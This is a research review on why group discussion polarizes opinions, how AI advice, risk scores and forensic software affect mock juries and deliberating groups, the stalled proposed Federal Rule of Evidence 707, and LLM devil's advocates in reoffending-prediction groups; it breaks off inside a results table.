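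### Why discussion can make opinions more extreme

In 1961 James Stoner, a student at MIT, asked management students what odds of success would justify a risk, such as leaving a secure job for a new company. Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, reports that 12 of Stoner's 13 groups made riskier decisions than their members had favoured beforehand, whereas psychologists had expected groups to compromise. In private answers afterwards, 39% of the students had become more willing to take risks, 16% had become more cautious, and the rest had not changed.

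Other dilemmas, such as whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain, made groups more cautious. The direction of the shift depended on which way members already leaned, and its size depended on how far they leaned.

In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found the same pattern in political attitudes. They studied 140 male secondary school students, according to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology*. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) describes how they compared each group's agreed position with its members' earlier ratings, then collected individual ratings again. Discussion strengthened the French students' positive attitudes towards Charles de Gaulle and negative attitudes towards Americans, as Brauer (1995) summarises.

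Researchers have mainly offered two explanations. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Group Decision Making* cites Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review for the view that both have held up over time.

According to the persuasive-arguments account, people change their minds when they hear good reasons they had not thought of, and a group that leans one way has more of these reasons on that side. Suppose each of three members knows two reasons for a plan that the others don't, and all three know the same single reason against it. After the discussion, each member knows six reasons for the plan and one against. If the reasons are equally strong, all three should favour the plan more than before.

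According to the social-comparison account, people want to be somewhat further than average in a direction the group admires. Someone who feels bold may find the others just as bold, and take a bolder position to stay ahead. This requires knowing only the others' positions. Sunstein cites an experiment in which people who saw others' positions without discussion shifted about half as much as those who talked. But they may also have treated those positions as evidence about the right answer.

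The two accounts make opposite predictions for a group with two camps of similar size. Sharing reasons should bring the camps together, because each has reasons the other has not heard, whereas social comparison should push them apart. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments with 455 students in which the camps moved much closer together. The usual polarization also appeared, but it was relatively small.

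*Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* takes the stronger position that social comparison is neither necessary nor sufficient for the effect. Witte and Ponocny (2024), in *Meta-analysis*, instead attribute the shift to conformity with a shared social value. They describe research in which people's arguments were on average no more extreme than their starting opinions, yet the groups agreed on more extreme answers. However, an average can miss the effect of the number of arguments, since six moderate arguments may be more persuasive than two.

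A more extreme view can also be a better one. If three people each have separate evidence that makes an outcome 60% likely, their combined evidence makes it about 77% likely.

### What AI advice should change

These accounts lead to different predictions about AI advice:

| AI advice | Persuasive arguments | Social comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the group's leaning, no reasons | Little effect | More polarization if members take it as a sign of which view others admire |
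| Agrees and adds new reasons | More polarization | The reasons add little |
| Opposes the leaning, no reasons | Little effect | Less polarization if it makes the other view more respectable |
| Opposes and adds new reasons | Less polarization, or a reversal | The reasons add little |

In the example with six reasons for the plan and one against, if the AI adds two new reasons in favour, the balance becomes eight to one. If it adds two new reasons against, the balance becomes six to three, the same two-to-one ratio each member started with, so the group should not shift. If it gives only reasons that members would have raised anyway, the final balance is still six to one.

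Whether a study detects polarization can depend on when it first measures opinions. If the AI gives everyone all six supporting reasons before they talk, opinions will shift while people read, and the discussion won't shift them further. A researcher who first asks for opinions after people have read the advice will find no polarization, even though the group ends up just as extreme.

An AI's rating can also move people because they treat it as evidence. Suppose a group's average rating is 7 out of 10, the AI's rating is 9, and people move 30% of the way towards the AI's rating. The average rises to 7.6. The same rise would happen if people worked alone, so it doesn't show that discussion polarized the group. An AI rating of 4 would lower the average to 6.1.

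### AI-guided reflection before a discussion

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* measured the quality of discussion and how extreme people's opinions were before and after they talked. Its AI gave no advice. The 1,173 US participants formed 391 groups of three, and each group discussed one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters.

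After reading a neutral summary of a policy, participants spent seven minutes reflecting with a chatbot, writing about the same questions unaided, or watching an unrelated video. They then discussed the policy by text for ten minutes. They rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 7 at the start, after the seven minutes, and after the discussion.

The chatbot asked people about the main reason for their view, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how someone might argue the other side. It was instructed not to persuade people, praise their positions, or try to make them less extreme. In one conversation, a participant opposed facial recognition on privacy grounds, and the chatbot raised the public-safety argument. The participant remained just as strongly opposed but later told the group that the technology could help find missing people.

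The researchers measured extremity as the distance from the midpoint of the scale, so it could range from 0 to 3. It rose clearly only in the 88 groups without members on opposing sides:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided groups | 2.08 | 2.39 |
| Two-sided groups | 1.92 | 1.96 |

One-sided groups moved about a third of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Everyone had read balanced material, which was not enough by itself to prevent the shift.

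It is unclear whether the chatbot reduced the rise in extremity in one-sided groups. Extremity rose by 0.24 points after reflection with the chatbot, 0.35 after unaided writing and 0.36 after the video. The reported p-value implies that, compared with the video, the chatbot could have done anything from preventing nearly all of the rise to making it about 0.1 points larger. The study would have needed about seven times as many one-sided groups to reliably detect a difference of 0.12 points.

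Before the discussion, unaided writing had made people slightly more extreme than the video had, by 0.13 points (p = 0.041). This was one of 18 comparisons made without correction for multiple testing, and chance alone would produce about one such result. The difference was gone by the end of the discussion.

The researchers also measured the gap between the most extreme opinions in each group. It narrowed by 0.37 points after the video, 0.45 after writing and 0.56 after the chatbot, so on average group members were not moving toward opposing views.

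The researchers did not assign people to one-sided and two-sided groups at random, which weakens the comparison between them. One-sided groups formed where most recruits leaned the same way, and made up 53% of the groups discussing broadcasting but 17% of those discussing facial recognition. The analysis adjusted for the topic and people's initial views, but other differences between the groups may remain.

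Average extremity can also miss group polarization in two-sided groups. If three members start at 2, 6 and 6 and all end at 6, the group has moved a long way in the direction it leaned. But average extremity has not changed, because each member is still two points from the midpoint of 4. The two-sided groups may therefore have polarized even though their average extremity stayed flat.

The chatbot's clearest benefit was higher scores for discussion quality, mainly in two-sided groups. These scores did not reliably improve in one-sided groups, whose members became more extreme.

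The quality scores may be biased because the same AI model guided the reflection and scored the discussions. If participants picked up its way of arguing, it may have given them higher scores for that. The researchers found that its scores agreed well with another model's and with human judgments of 108 messages, but this does not fully remove the concern.

The chatbot also made people change their minds earlier. During the seven minutes, 30% of those who used it changed their rating, compared with 17% of those who watched the video. The chatbot users then changed their ratings less during the discussion, and the total change was about the same in both groups. This fits the idea that people who consider new reasons in advance have fewer left to discover when they talk.

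### Experiments that come close

No experiment seems to have given human groups shared AI advice and measured how extreme members' opinions were before and after they discussed it. The closest studies either don't take these measurements or don't study human groups.

Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, ran two experiments with 1,786 and 2,611 people. Groups of four or five discussed whether healthcare should use AI, and in some groups a bot added an argument missing from the discussion after two, five and eight minutes. In the first experiment, members of groups with the bot raised an average of 16.2 distinct arguments, compared with 14.7 without it. The researchers asked for participants' opinions beforehand but did not report whether those opinions became more extreme.

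The persuasive-arguments account suggests that such a bot would usually reduce polarization. Suppose its list has ten arguments on each side, and the group has already used seven in favour and three against. If the bot picks an unused argument at random, there is a 70% chance that it will be an argument against.

*The Empty Chair* (2025) also proposes using language models to raise missing perspectives. It cites an event in Colorado where liberals moved further left and conservatives moved further right after discussing three political issues. But it also cites research suggesting that like-minded groups can become less extreme if the discussion has enough structure.

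Opposing arguments from an AI can moderate individuals' views. In two experiments by Hruschka and Appel (2026), with 1,035 participants in total, chatbots made people's most polarized political views less extreme by arguing against those views. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* describes an experiment on immigration policy with 838 people. An AI, paid human persuaders and a fixed text all moved people towards moderate positions, with no reliable difference between the three. The arguments may therefore have mattered more than their source. A group could weaken this effect if its members helped each other dismiss the AI's arguments, or strengthen it if one of them adopted those arguments.

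A discussion can become more civil without changing people's opinions. The Decoder's *chatbots can improve online political debate* reports an experiment in which an AI suggested ways to rephrase messages in political conversations. The suggestions reduced divisiveness and improved the conversations, but people's views on policy stayed the same.

Studies of groups made only of AI agents cannot supply the missing evidence. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, encouraging agents to express their values made them talk more but did not produce the increase in polarization that research on people predicts.

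### What a yes-or-no answer hides

A yes-or-no task cannot show whether discussion made a group more extreme. Suppose three people put a defendant's chance of reoffending at 55%, 60% and 65% before talking, and at 80%, 85% and 90% afterward. All three would answer "will reoffend" both times.

Such a task can also make opinions appear to have shifted when they have not, because a majority vote amplifies whichever answer is already more common. It is therefore unclear whether the groups that followed COMPAS more often than individuals did had polarized. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* has a similar limitation, because its groups voted for a job candidate and the vote does not show how strongly members preferred that person.

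Participants could instead rate defendants privately on COMPAS's ten-point scale before the advice, after it, and again after the discussion. The group would also give a joint rating, which researchers should analyse separately. Sunstein notes that a unanimity rule may favour members with extreme views if they are the most confident and least willing to give way. The joint rating could then become more extreme even if most private opinions had not.

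Researchers should ask everyone for a new rating instead of relying on people to report changes. In an experiment by Shirado (2025), people discussing controversial topics could update their stance during the session, but did so in only 6.4% of cases. The cases that groups discuss should also leave room for ratings to shift in either direction, since someone who starts at 10, the end of the scale, cannot become more extreme.

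The four-cell design would separate the effect of the advice from that of the discussion. With invented figures, the average movement in the direction people first leaned might be:

| | Without AI advice | With AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Groups | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Groups with AI advice moved furthest, but discussion added 0.4 points whether or not people had advice. These figures would therefore not be evidence that advice makes discussion more polarizing.

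In *DeliberationBench* (2026), opinions became more polarized over 4,088 conversations between one person and an AI (p < 0.01), but the difference from the control group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Without a control group, the researchers could easily have attributed the whole change to the AI.

Researchers could also vary whether the AI agrees with the group's leaning and whether it gives reasons. If its rating had about the same effect with or without new reasons, the persuasive-arguments account would be harder to defend. They could also compare the ratings with the recorded outcomes to see whether more extreme ratings were more accurate.

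## Mock juries given risk scores and machine-produced forensic evidence

Most juries must agree on an answer, and some already hear advice from a formula or a computer program. Risk estimates come up when a US state asks to confine a sex offender who has finished a prison sentence. Scurich and Krauss (2013), in *The Effect of Adjusted Actuarial Risk Assessment on Mock-Jurors' Decisions*, counted 20 states, plus the federal government, with laws that allow this. The main dispute is usually whether the person is likely to offend again, and experts often use a scored checklist to help them judge this. In Texas, juries in death-penalty cases must also judge whether the defendant would probably be violent in future.

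An expert may also tell a jury that software has matched two DNA samples or fingerprints, and researchers are developing similar programs for bullets. Judges usually decide on bail and sentences, so juries rarely see COMPAS predictions like the ones that groups of two or three discussed in the reoffending experiment.

Most research on this evidence uses mock jurors, who read about a simulated trial and decide alone. Wittlin (2016) points out in *The Results of Deliberation* that deliberating mock juries are expensive and hard to organise. The usual experiment therefore measures the opinions people would bring into the jury room, but not what the jury would do with them.

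### Risk scores that an expert raises or lowers

Scurich and Krauss gave 362 US adults, each working alone, a summary of a commitment hearing based on a real case from Minnesota. The man in the case was finishing ten years in prison for molesting two young children. He did not dispute his offences or his personality disorder, so participants had to decide only whether he was likely to offend again. Their instructions required proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

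Some participants learned that the man had scored low or high on the Static-99, an actuarial test, which means that it combines known risk factors by a fixed formula. Some also learned a psychologist's own opinion that the risk was low or high. The psychologist considered exactly the same factors as the test and gave no reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with it. This produced nine versions of the case, with about 40 readers each. The table shows how many voted to confine the man:

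| Psychologist's opinion | No score | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 78% | 100% |
| Low risk | 76% | 59% | 88% |
| High risk | 87% | 85% | 92% |

When the score was low, 59% voted for confinement if the psychologist agreed with it, and 85% if he raised the estimate to high. When the score was high, a lower estimate from the psychologist made no reliable difference (88% compared with 92%). Scurich and Krauss conclude that an expert's adjustment matters only when it raises the risk.

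The first row of the table makes this less certain. Compared with hearing only the score, raising a low score increased votes for confinement by 7 percentage points, and lowering a high score reduced them by 12. Much of the 26-point gap arises because few people voted for confinement when both assessments were low. With about 40 people in each cell, a simple test of whether the 26-point effect is larger than the 4-point effect gives a p-value of about 0.06. The experiment suggests that upward adjustments have more influence, but a larger experiment would be needed to confirm this.

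Participants also judged the assessment by its result. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated its quality and persuasiveness at 8.5 on average when the score was high and 6.4 when it was low, although the method was the same. The difference appeared only among people who voted for confinement, and not among the few who voted for release. Scurich and Krauss call this motivated reasoning, the tendency to accept evidence more readily when it supports the outcome one wants. Some participants may instead have found a low estimate hard to believe after reading about the man's crimes, since 89% of those who saw no assessment voted to confine him.

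Experts often adjust risk scores, and the adjustments do not seem to improve accuracy. In the published appeals that Scurich and Krauss reviewed, experts almost always adjusted the score, and every adjustment raised it. They also cite a study of 100 real assessments in which clinicians changed nearly a third of the scores and made the predictions less accurate. A jury that trusts the clinician's adjusted score over the original may therefore be relying on the less accurate one.

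### Machine-learning risk assessments and an AI's view of the sentence

The Static-99 is a short checklist. *Publics' Perceptions of Machine Learning Based Risk Assessments* (Fine, 2021), a master's thesis at Arizona State University, reports two experiments on whether people treat more advanced methods differently. Participants worked alone in both.

In the first study, 361 people read about a man convicted of setting fire to his former girlfriend's workplace. A neuroscientist scanned the man's brain and predicted a low or high risk of reoffending, either by personal judgment or with a machine-learning program. Participants rated the program less ethical than the expert (3.8 compared with 4.5 on a 9-point scale, p = 0.002), but they recommended almost the same punishment whichever method they read about (p = 0.814).

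A high-risk prediction raised participants' rating of how likely the man was to reoffend from 6.3 to 7.1 out of 9, and the rise did not differ reliably between the expert and the program. This suggests that people may dislike such programs but rely on them as much as on experts. The punishments participants chose are weaker evidence for this, because they did not depend reliably on whether the prediction was low or high (p = 0.310). If people ignored the prediction when choosing a punishment, its source could hardly matter.

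As with the Static-99, people rated assessments of high risk as more believable than assessments of low risk (5.5 versus 3.6), regardless of who or what had made them.

The second experiment was about bail. Each of 447 people read three cases and three kinds of assessment: a forensic psychologist's opinion, a checklist and a machine-learning program. Fine told them that all three were 90% accurate. Participants rated how strongly they would recommend each method for their own area, giving the psychologist 72 out of 100, the checklist 64 and the program 54. Yet they were about equally willing to grant bail after reading each kind of assessment.

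The average bail they set did differ, at about $29,300 after the program's assessment, $26,100 after the psychologist's and $16,300 after the checklist's (p = 0.041). Fine thinks the difference may be due to chance, since distrust of machines would not explain why the psychologist's figure was so much closer to the program's than to the checklist's. Every assessment put the defendant at low risk, so the experiment could not show how far people would have followed a different prediction.

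Under Japan's lay judge system, citizens deliberate with professional judges on both the verdict and the sentence. In *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) tested whether people in that position would follow a judge more than an AI. They recruited 1,735 people for one experiment and 1,731 for another, and all of them decided alone.

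Participants read about a killing within a family and chose a sentence on a scale from 1 (suspended) to 8 (prison). Some versions included strong mitigating circumstances, such as years of domestic violence by the victim. A judge and an AI always gave opposing recommendations, one for prison and the other for a suspended sentence. The researchers expected people to side with the judge when the case called for sympathy.

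Sentences were about the same whichever of the two recommended prison (p = 0.75 in the first experiment and 0.10 in the second). The results make a difference of more than about half a point on the scale unlikely. Mitigating circumstances had a much larger effect, lowering the average sentence from 5.2 to 3.4 in the first experiment and from 6.0 to 3.6 in the second.

Watamura and colleagues take this to mean that people gave the judge and the AI equal weight, but that weight could be zero. Suppose a judge's recommendation moves people *J* points towards it and an AI's moves them *A* points. Because the two always disagreed, the experiment can measure only *J* − *A*, which is zero if both recommendations move people by two points or if people ignore both. To separate these possibilities, some participants would have to see the judge and the AI agree, or see no recommendation.

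More than half of the participants got at least one of three simple questions about the case wrong, so the main analyses used only 787 people from the first experiment and 860 from the second. People who read carefully may weigh advice differently from those who don't. On a real panel, the professional judge would also be in the room and have a vote, which could make siding with the AI much harder.

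### Bullet matches

Forensic software gives jurors a different kind of advice. Its output concerns one fact in the case, and the jurors decide what follows from it. *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (Rogers and Vanderplas, 2023) studied a program that compares bullets.

The spiral grooves inside a gun barrel leave bands of fine scratches on each bullet. An examiner normally compares these bands under a microscope and judges by eye whether two bullets came from the same gun. The program scans each band in three dimensions, takes a cross-section and smooths it into a profile. A machine-learning model then compares every band on one bullet with every band on the other and scores each pair from 0 to 1. If the same gun fired both bullets, a whole series of neighbouring bands around them should score high. The program averages the scores in the best-fitting series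 to get one match score.

In the experiment, 569 people read part of a robbery trial, alone and online. The only evidence against the defendant was a comparison between a bullet from the scene and a gun from his car. The examiner reported a match, no match or an inconclusive result. Some participants also read that the program supported the examiner's conclusion, with a score of 0.989 for the match, 0.034 for the non-match and 0.34 for the inconclusive result. One of the program's developers then explained how it worked and what its limits were.

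The program had no detectable effect on how reliable, credible or scientific the evidence seemed. One reason was a ceiling effect, since people who already consider a witness "extremely" reliable cannot give a higher rating after hearing that a computer agrees. Across all conditions, 89% of participants chose one of the top two answers out of seven when rating the reliability of the examiner's comparison, and 94% did so for the examiner's credibility. Rogers and Vanderplas suggest adding more doubt to the testimony, for example by mentioning error rates and wrongful convictions.

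Verdicts had more room to change after a match, when 62% of participants would convict, compared with 7% after an inconclusive result and 5% after a non-match. But only 75 people read about a match that involved the program and 107 about one that didn't, so the experiment could usually detect only differences in conviction rates of about 20 percentage points or more.

The verdicts were fairly sensible. Participants who would not convict despite a match put the chance that the gun was used in the crime at 76% on average, and the chance that the defendant committed the crime at 60%. Many evidently saw that a match does not show who fired the gun. Participants also showed no sign of mistaking the match score for a probability of guilt, which had been one of the researchers' concerns.

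Numbers from forensic software can also have too little effect. Rogers and Vanderplas cite an earlier experiment on FRStat, a program that estimates how many times more likely two fingerprints are to correspond as closely as they do if they come from the same person than if they come from different people. Participants, who answered individually, thought the defendant was about as likely to have left the print when this number was 10 as when it was 100,000.

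The two numbers should lead to very different conclusions. If the other evidence puts the odds that the defendant left the print at 1 to 1,000, a result of 10 raises them to 1 to 100, or about 1%. A result of 100,000 raises them to 100 to 1, or about 99%. Jurors who hear only "the computer found a match" both times would be far too sure the defendant left the print in the first case or not sure enough in the second.

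The bullet program always agreed with the examiner, so the experiment could not show what jurors do when the two conflict or when both are wrong. Their agreement is also weaker evidence if the program's score influenced the examiner.

### Face-recognition scores

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) shows how this influence can arise, though it tested face matching and did not ask for verdicts. In the experiment, 149 people acting as examiners, each working alone, compared a photograph of a robber with three faces that a program had supposedly found. The researchers randomly assigned the three faces confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84.

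Participants rated whichever face had the score of 98 as most similar to the robber, at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.6 for the face with 90 and 3.2 for the face with 84. But the scores did not affect whom they identified. Among the 110 people who picked someone, 35% chose the face with the highest score, 32% the middle one and 34% the lowest. All three scores may have looked high enough to make a match plausible, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would treat a score of 40.

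In a second task, random information about the suspects' past did affect identifications. Of those who picked someone, 51% chose the man described as having convictions for similar crimes, 26% the man described as being in prison at the time, and 23% the man described as having served in the military. The first task used White faces and the second Black ones, so the difficulty of the faces could also explain the different results. Participants were also not very attentive, as only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors on a six-item check.

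None of the faces belonged to the robber, yet 74% of people picked someone in the first task and 57% in the second. If a case like this reached court, a jury might hear that an examiner had identified the defendant and, separately, that the defendant had a criminal record. Stewart and Kukucka warn that jurors could then count the record twice, because it had already influenced the identification. Asking the examiner to decide before seeing either the score or the record would keep the identification independent of both.

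### What changed when juries deliberated

Two sets of experiments show how discussion affects the way jurors judge expert evidence, though neither involved AI advice. *Study of Juror Judgments* (Martin and Moore, 2018) summarises three experiments funded by the US Department of Justice's research agency. Nicholas Schweitzer of Arizona State University showed people eligible for jury service a filmed trial with fingerprint or bite-mark evidence. The participants answered questions, deliberated as a jury, and answered again.

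In the first experiment, jurors' opinions depended more on the examiner's experience than on whether anyone had scientifically validated the method, but the examiner's experience did not seem to affect the juries' verdicts. *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness* (2016) reports a similar pattern from an online experiment and a realistic jury simulation. The examiner's background strongly influenced how people judged the evidence, while the sophistication of the technology had no effect. Scientific testing of the method mattered online but not in the simulation. These results give little support to the fear that jurors are too easily impressed by advanced technology.

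In Schweitzer's second experiment, jurors at first paid little attention to the possibility of evidence in the defendant's favour. During deliberation, this possibility grew in influence until it mattered as much as the examiner's experience. This looks like an improvement, since the possibility was relevant, but part of the change could have come from thinking about the case for longer.

The third experiment tested what happens when an examiner admits that the analysis may contain errors. The admission reduced the value of bite mark evidence but made fingerprint analysis more credible. Schweitzer suggests that jurors trusted fingerprints more before the trial began, so an honest witness may have seemed more convincing.

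*Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) tested whether discussion helps jurors tell a good expert from a bad one. The 192 students formed 32 six-person juries, which deliberated for up to half an hour. In the mock case, a man claimed that chemicals at work had caused his cancer. One side's expert presented a sound study on rats, and the other's presented a study with no control group and an unrealistic way of giving the chemicals. The researchers varied which side had the better expert, so they could count a verdict for that side as accurate.

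Lawyers questioned both experts about their pay and credentials. In half of the juries, the cross-examination also exposed the flaws in the weaker study. Salerno and colleagues report that discussion made jurors in these juries more accurate. In the other juries, discussion tended to make jurors who dislike effortful thinking less accurate (p = 0.058).

Jurors' ratings of the experts support the idea that exposing the flaws made discussion more useful. In juries that had heard about the flaws, the better expert's lead on a 6-point credibility scale grew from 0.1 to 1.6 points during discussion. In the other juries, it rose from −0.2 to 0.4.

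The accuracy scores are less clear. They combine each juror's verdict and confidence on a scale from 1 to 22, and the simple averages rose by about 1.2 points in both conditions. The claim that discussion helped only when the lawyer exposed the flaws therefore depends on a statistical model that also includes a measure of how much each juror enjoys thinking.

The verdicts are also hard to reconcile with those scores. Of the 32 juries, 13 agreed on the better-supported verdict, about six reached no agreement, and the remaining 13 or so unanimously chose the wrong verdict. Yet jurors' private scores after deliberation averaged about 17 out of 22, and any score above 11 favours the better-supported verdict. The average could hardly be so high unless many jurors privately disagreed with their jury or had almost no confidence in its verdict.

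In the transcripts, about 80% of jurors' comments on the experts were about the research itself, and 14% were about the experts' backgrounds, such as their credentials and pay. Juries that spent somewhat more of their discussion on backgrounds were more likely to reach the better-supported verdict (p = 0.048), apparently because jurors who already favoured the better study became more persuasive when they also talked about backgrounds. The evidence comes from only 32 juries, but it shows that a group can reach the right verdict partly because of arguments that have little to do with the quality of the research.

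Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that discussion can improve how jurors use expert evidence, especially if someone has already pointed out its flaws. Jurors who see only a match score don't know of any flaws to discuss. If the program often fails with damaged bullets, for example, a lawyer or an opposing expert would have to explain this before deliberation could help the jury take it into account.

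### Awards of money

Some juries also decide how much a defendant must pay, and discussion tends to push these awards up. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman called this the severity shift in 2000. In their study, about 3,000 people served on some 500 mock juries of six and considered cases in which a company had injured someone. Before deliberating, each juror privately wrote down how much to punish the company.

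When jurors rated the deserved punishment on a scale, discussion produced ordinary group polarization, towards either severity or leniency. But when juries set an amount in dollars, the award was usually higher than the median amount their members had favoured before discussion. In 27% of cases it was at least as high as the largest amount any member had favoured.

Averaging could account for part of a rise above the median. Suppose six jurors privately favour $100,000, $200,000, $400,000, $600,000, $1 million and $5 million. The median is $500,000, but the $5 million figure pulls the average up to about $1.2 million, so a jury that just averaged its members' figures would appear to have become more severe. Averaging cannot explain an award of $5 million or more, though. The researchers suggested that people who argue for a larger punishment have an advantage in discussion, because being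 tough on a company that has hurt someone is easier to defend than being lenient.

### Projecting jurors' votes onto juries

Since most studies test people alone, it is tempting to calculate what juries would have done with the same evidence. Wittlin developed a computer model for this purpose. Like the decision schemes used to analyse smaller groups, it converts a jury's first vote into the chance of each verdict, but it uses a smooth curve:

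chance of conviction = 1 / (1 + e^(−*c*(*S*/*N* − *b*)))

Here *S* is the number of jurors who initially favour conviction and *N* is the size of the jury. The threshold *b* is the share of jurors initially favouring conviction at which the two verdicts are equally likely, and *c* sets how quickly the chance of conviction changes around that point. For criminal trials, Wittlin uses *b* = 0.67 and *c* = 18. A jury of 12 then convicts about 4% of the time if six members initially favour conviction, 49% if eight do, and 95% if ten do. The threshold is above one half because the reasonable-doubt standard favours acquittal.

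As with decision schemes, combining this curve with the chance of each starting split converts the share of individuals who would convict into the share of juries that would. If half of all individuals would convict, only about 16% of juries would.

The same calculation gives surprising results for the bullet experiment. After a match, 62% of individuals would convict, but only about 38% of juries would. For the Static-99 experiment, it gives:

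| Score and psychologist's opinion | Individuals who vote to confine | Juries that would confine |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, psychologist agrees | 59% | 33% |
| Low score, psychologist raises it | 85% | 89% |
| High score, psychologist lowers it | 88% | 93% |
| High score, psychologist agrees | 92% | 97% |

The gap between the first two rows grows from 26 points to 56, while the gap between the last two stays at 4. As with majority voting, evidence matters most when opinion is close to the tipping point, which here is about two thirds.

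Research on real juries gives some support to this approach. Wittlin cites interviews after 225 trials in which the first ballot nearly always decided the outcome, and later research in which about 90% of juries reached the verdict that most members initially favoured. If discussion rarely reverses a majority, it makes sense to start with the first vote.

But the figures depend heavily on the threshold, and researchers disagree about it. Estimates from mock juries run from 0.62 to 0.75, and research on real juries suggests that the advantage for acquittal may be weaker. In the bullet case, where 62% of individuals favored conviction, juries would convict 49% of the time with a threshold of 0.62 and 22% with a threshold of 0.75.

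Projecting jury rates also magnifies sampling error. The 59% in the Static-99 experiment has a 95% confidence interval from 48% to 70%. Converting the ends of that interval gives jury rates of 14% and 58%, a range twice as wide. A study with 40 people per condition is too small for this kind of calculation, even if the model of deliberation is correct.

The assumption that evidence affects a verdict only through the first vote is harder to fix. In Schweitzer's second experiment, evidence in the defendant's favour had little influence until jurors discussed it, so a projection from their first opinions would have missed most of its effect. A projection could also overestimate an effect, because a match score might sway individual jurors but lose its influence once one of them remembers a flaw that a lawyer exposed. Wittlin's model also leaves out juries that cannot agree, and it cannot predict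 awards of money, so it would not reproduce the severity shift.

Projections are therefore most useful for finding cases worth testing with real deliberation. In the Static-99 experiment, that case would be the low score that a psychologist either confirms or raises. The model predicts a 56-point difference between those two conditions, and twenty deliberating juries in each would usually be enough to detect it.

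### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

A judge can also keep unreliable evidence from the jury. In US federal courts, Rule 702 allows expert testimony only if it rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably. Proposed Rule 707 would require machine-generated evidence to meet the same standards, as the Cyberjustice Laboratory at the University of Montreal explains. It is meant for output that a party offers without an expert witness but that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the drafters' example of a patient who uses an AI diagnostic report to show that a doctor missed a disease.

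The proposal is not in force. The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish it, with the Department of Justice opposed. Its December 2025 report lists the proposal among the amendments out for public comment (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2025). The comment period ended in February 2026, and the committee's *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) lists the proposal for the May 2026 meeting.

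The committee then decided not to advance the rule to the next stage, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Any version was still more than three years from taking effect. The committee planned to gather more views at a small conference in autumn 2026, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The American Bar Association opposes the rule because it believes the existing rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis.

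In the bullet and Static-99 experiments, an expert presented the result, so a federal judge could already have applied Rule 702. Rule 707 addresses cases in which no expert testifies about a program's output, and these may be harder for a jury. In the experiment by Salerno and colleagues, discussion best helped jurors distinguish the stronger expert from the weaker one when a lawyer had exposed the weaker one's mistakes under cross-examination. Without an expert witness, the lawyer has nobody to cross-examine about the program's output.

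Lawyers and judges have also proposed telling jurors about a program's error rate and limitations. The proposal deserves testing before courts rely on it. In Schweitzer's third experiment, admitting that the analysis could be wrong made jurors trust fingerprint evidence more, and a warning about software that jurors already trust could also increase their trust in it.

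## AI that takes part in the discussion

In most of the experiments so far, an AI gave its answer and people then discussed it among themselves. Researchers have also had language models join the discussion as an objector that argues against an answer, a facilitator that steers the conversation without recommending anything, or a teammate that offers opinions and sometimes has a vote.

Only some of these experiments found a change in what groups decided. One of the four AI objectors compared made groups slightly more accurate. In one experiment, groups with AI facilitators made many more correct choices, but a larger experiment found no improvement. An AI teammate helped teams choose correctly in one experiment, but only when it had the right information. The other effects were on how people talked and how they felt about the discussion.

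### A language model as devil's advocate

A devil's advocate argues against the view a group is about to accept, whether or not they believe the objection. Chiang and colleagues cite research in which this made groups re-examine their reasoning and make better decisions. But people who only play the part tend to be less persuasive than people who really disagree. They may also worry about being accepted by the group, which is not a concern for a language model.

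In 2024 the team tested this idea on the task from its earlier reoffending experiment, in which groups had accepted wrong advice more often than individuals. This time 350 online participants formed 120 groups of three, some of which later lost a member. For each of eight defendants, members privately predicted whether the defendant would reoffend, saw the prediction of a model called RiskComp, discussed the case and predicted again. The majority's final prediction became the group's decision, so members did not have to agree.

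To make RiskComp less accurate for one group, the researchers left Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult offences out of its training data. In tests, it was right for 66% of defendants overall but only 48% of this group. It did worse on the defendants used in the experiment, where it was right for 37.5% of the excluded group and 62.5% of the others, or about 56% overall. Participants had no warning of this, because the practice cases included nobody from the excluded group and RiskComp was right on 75% of those cases.

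Some groups had no devil's advocate. The others had one of four, all built on GPT-3.5-turbo. Two opposed RiskComp's prediction, and two opposed the prediction most members had made privately. In each pair, one was static and posted three short criticisms before the discussion. The other was interactive and, whenever a member gave a reason for the prediction it opposed, replied with a sentence or two questioning that reason.

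The researchers compared each group with the other groups that judged the same defendants, and measured the differences in standard deviations. The table shows how groups with each devil's advocate differed from those without one:

| Devil's advocate | Groups | Accuracy | Following correct advice | Following wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes the AI, interactive | 28 | +0.135 (p = 0.047) | No reliable change | No reliable change |
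| Opposes the AI, static | 28 | No reliable change | +0.200 (p = 0.062) | No reliable change |
| Opposes the majority, interactive | 17 | No reliable change | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Opposes the majority, static | 23 | No reliable change | No reliable change | No reliable change |

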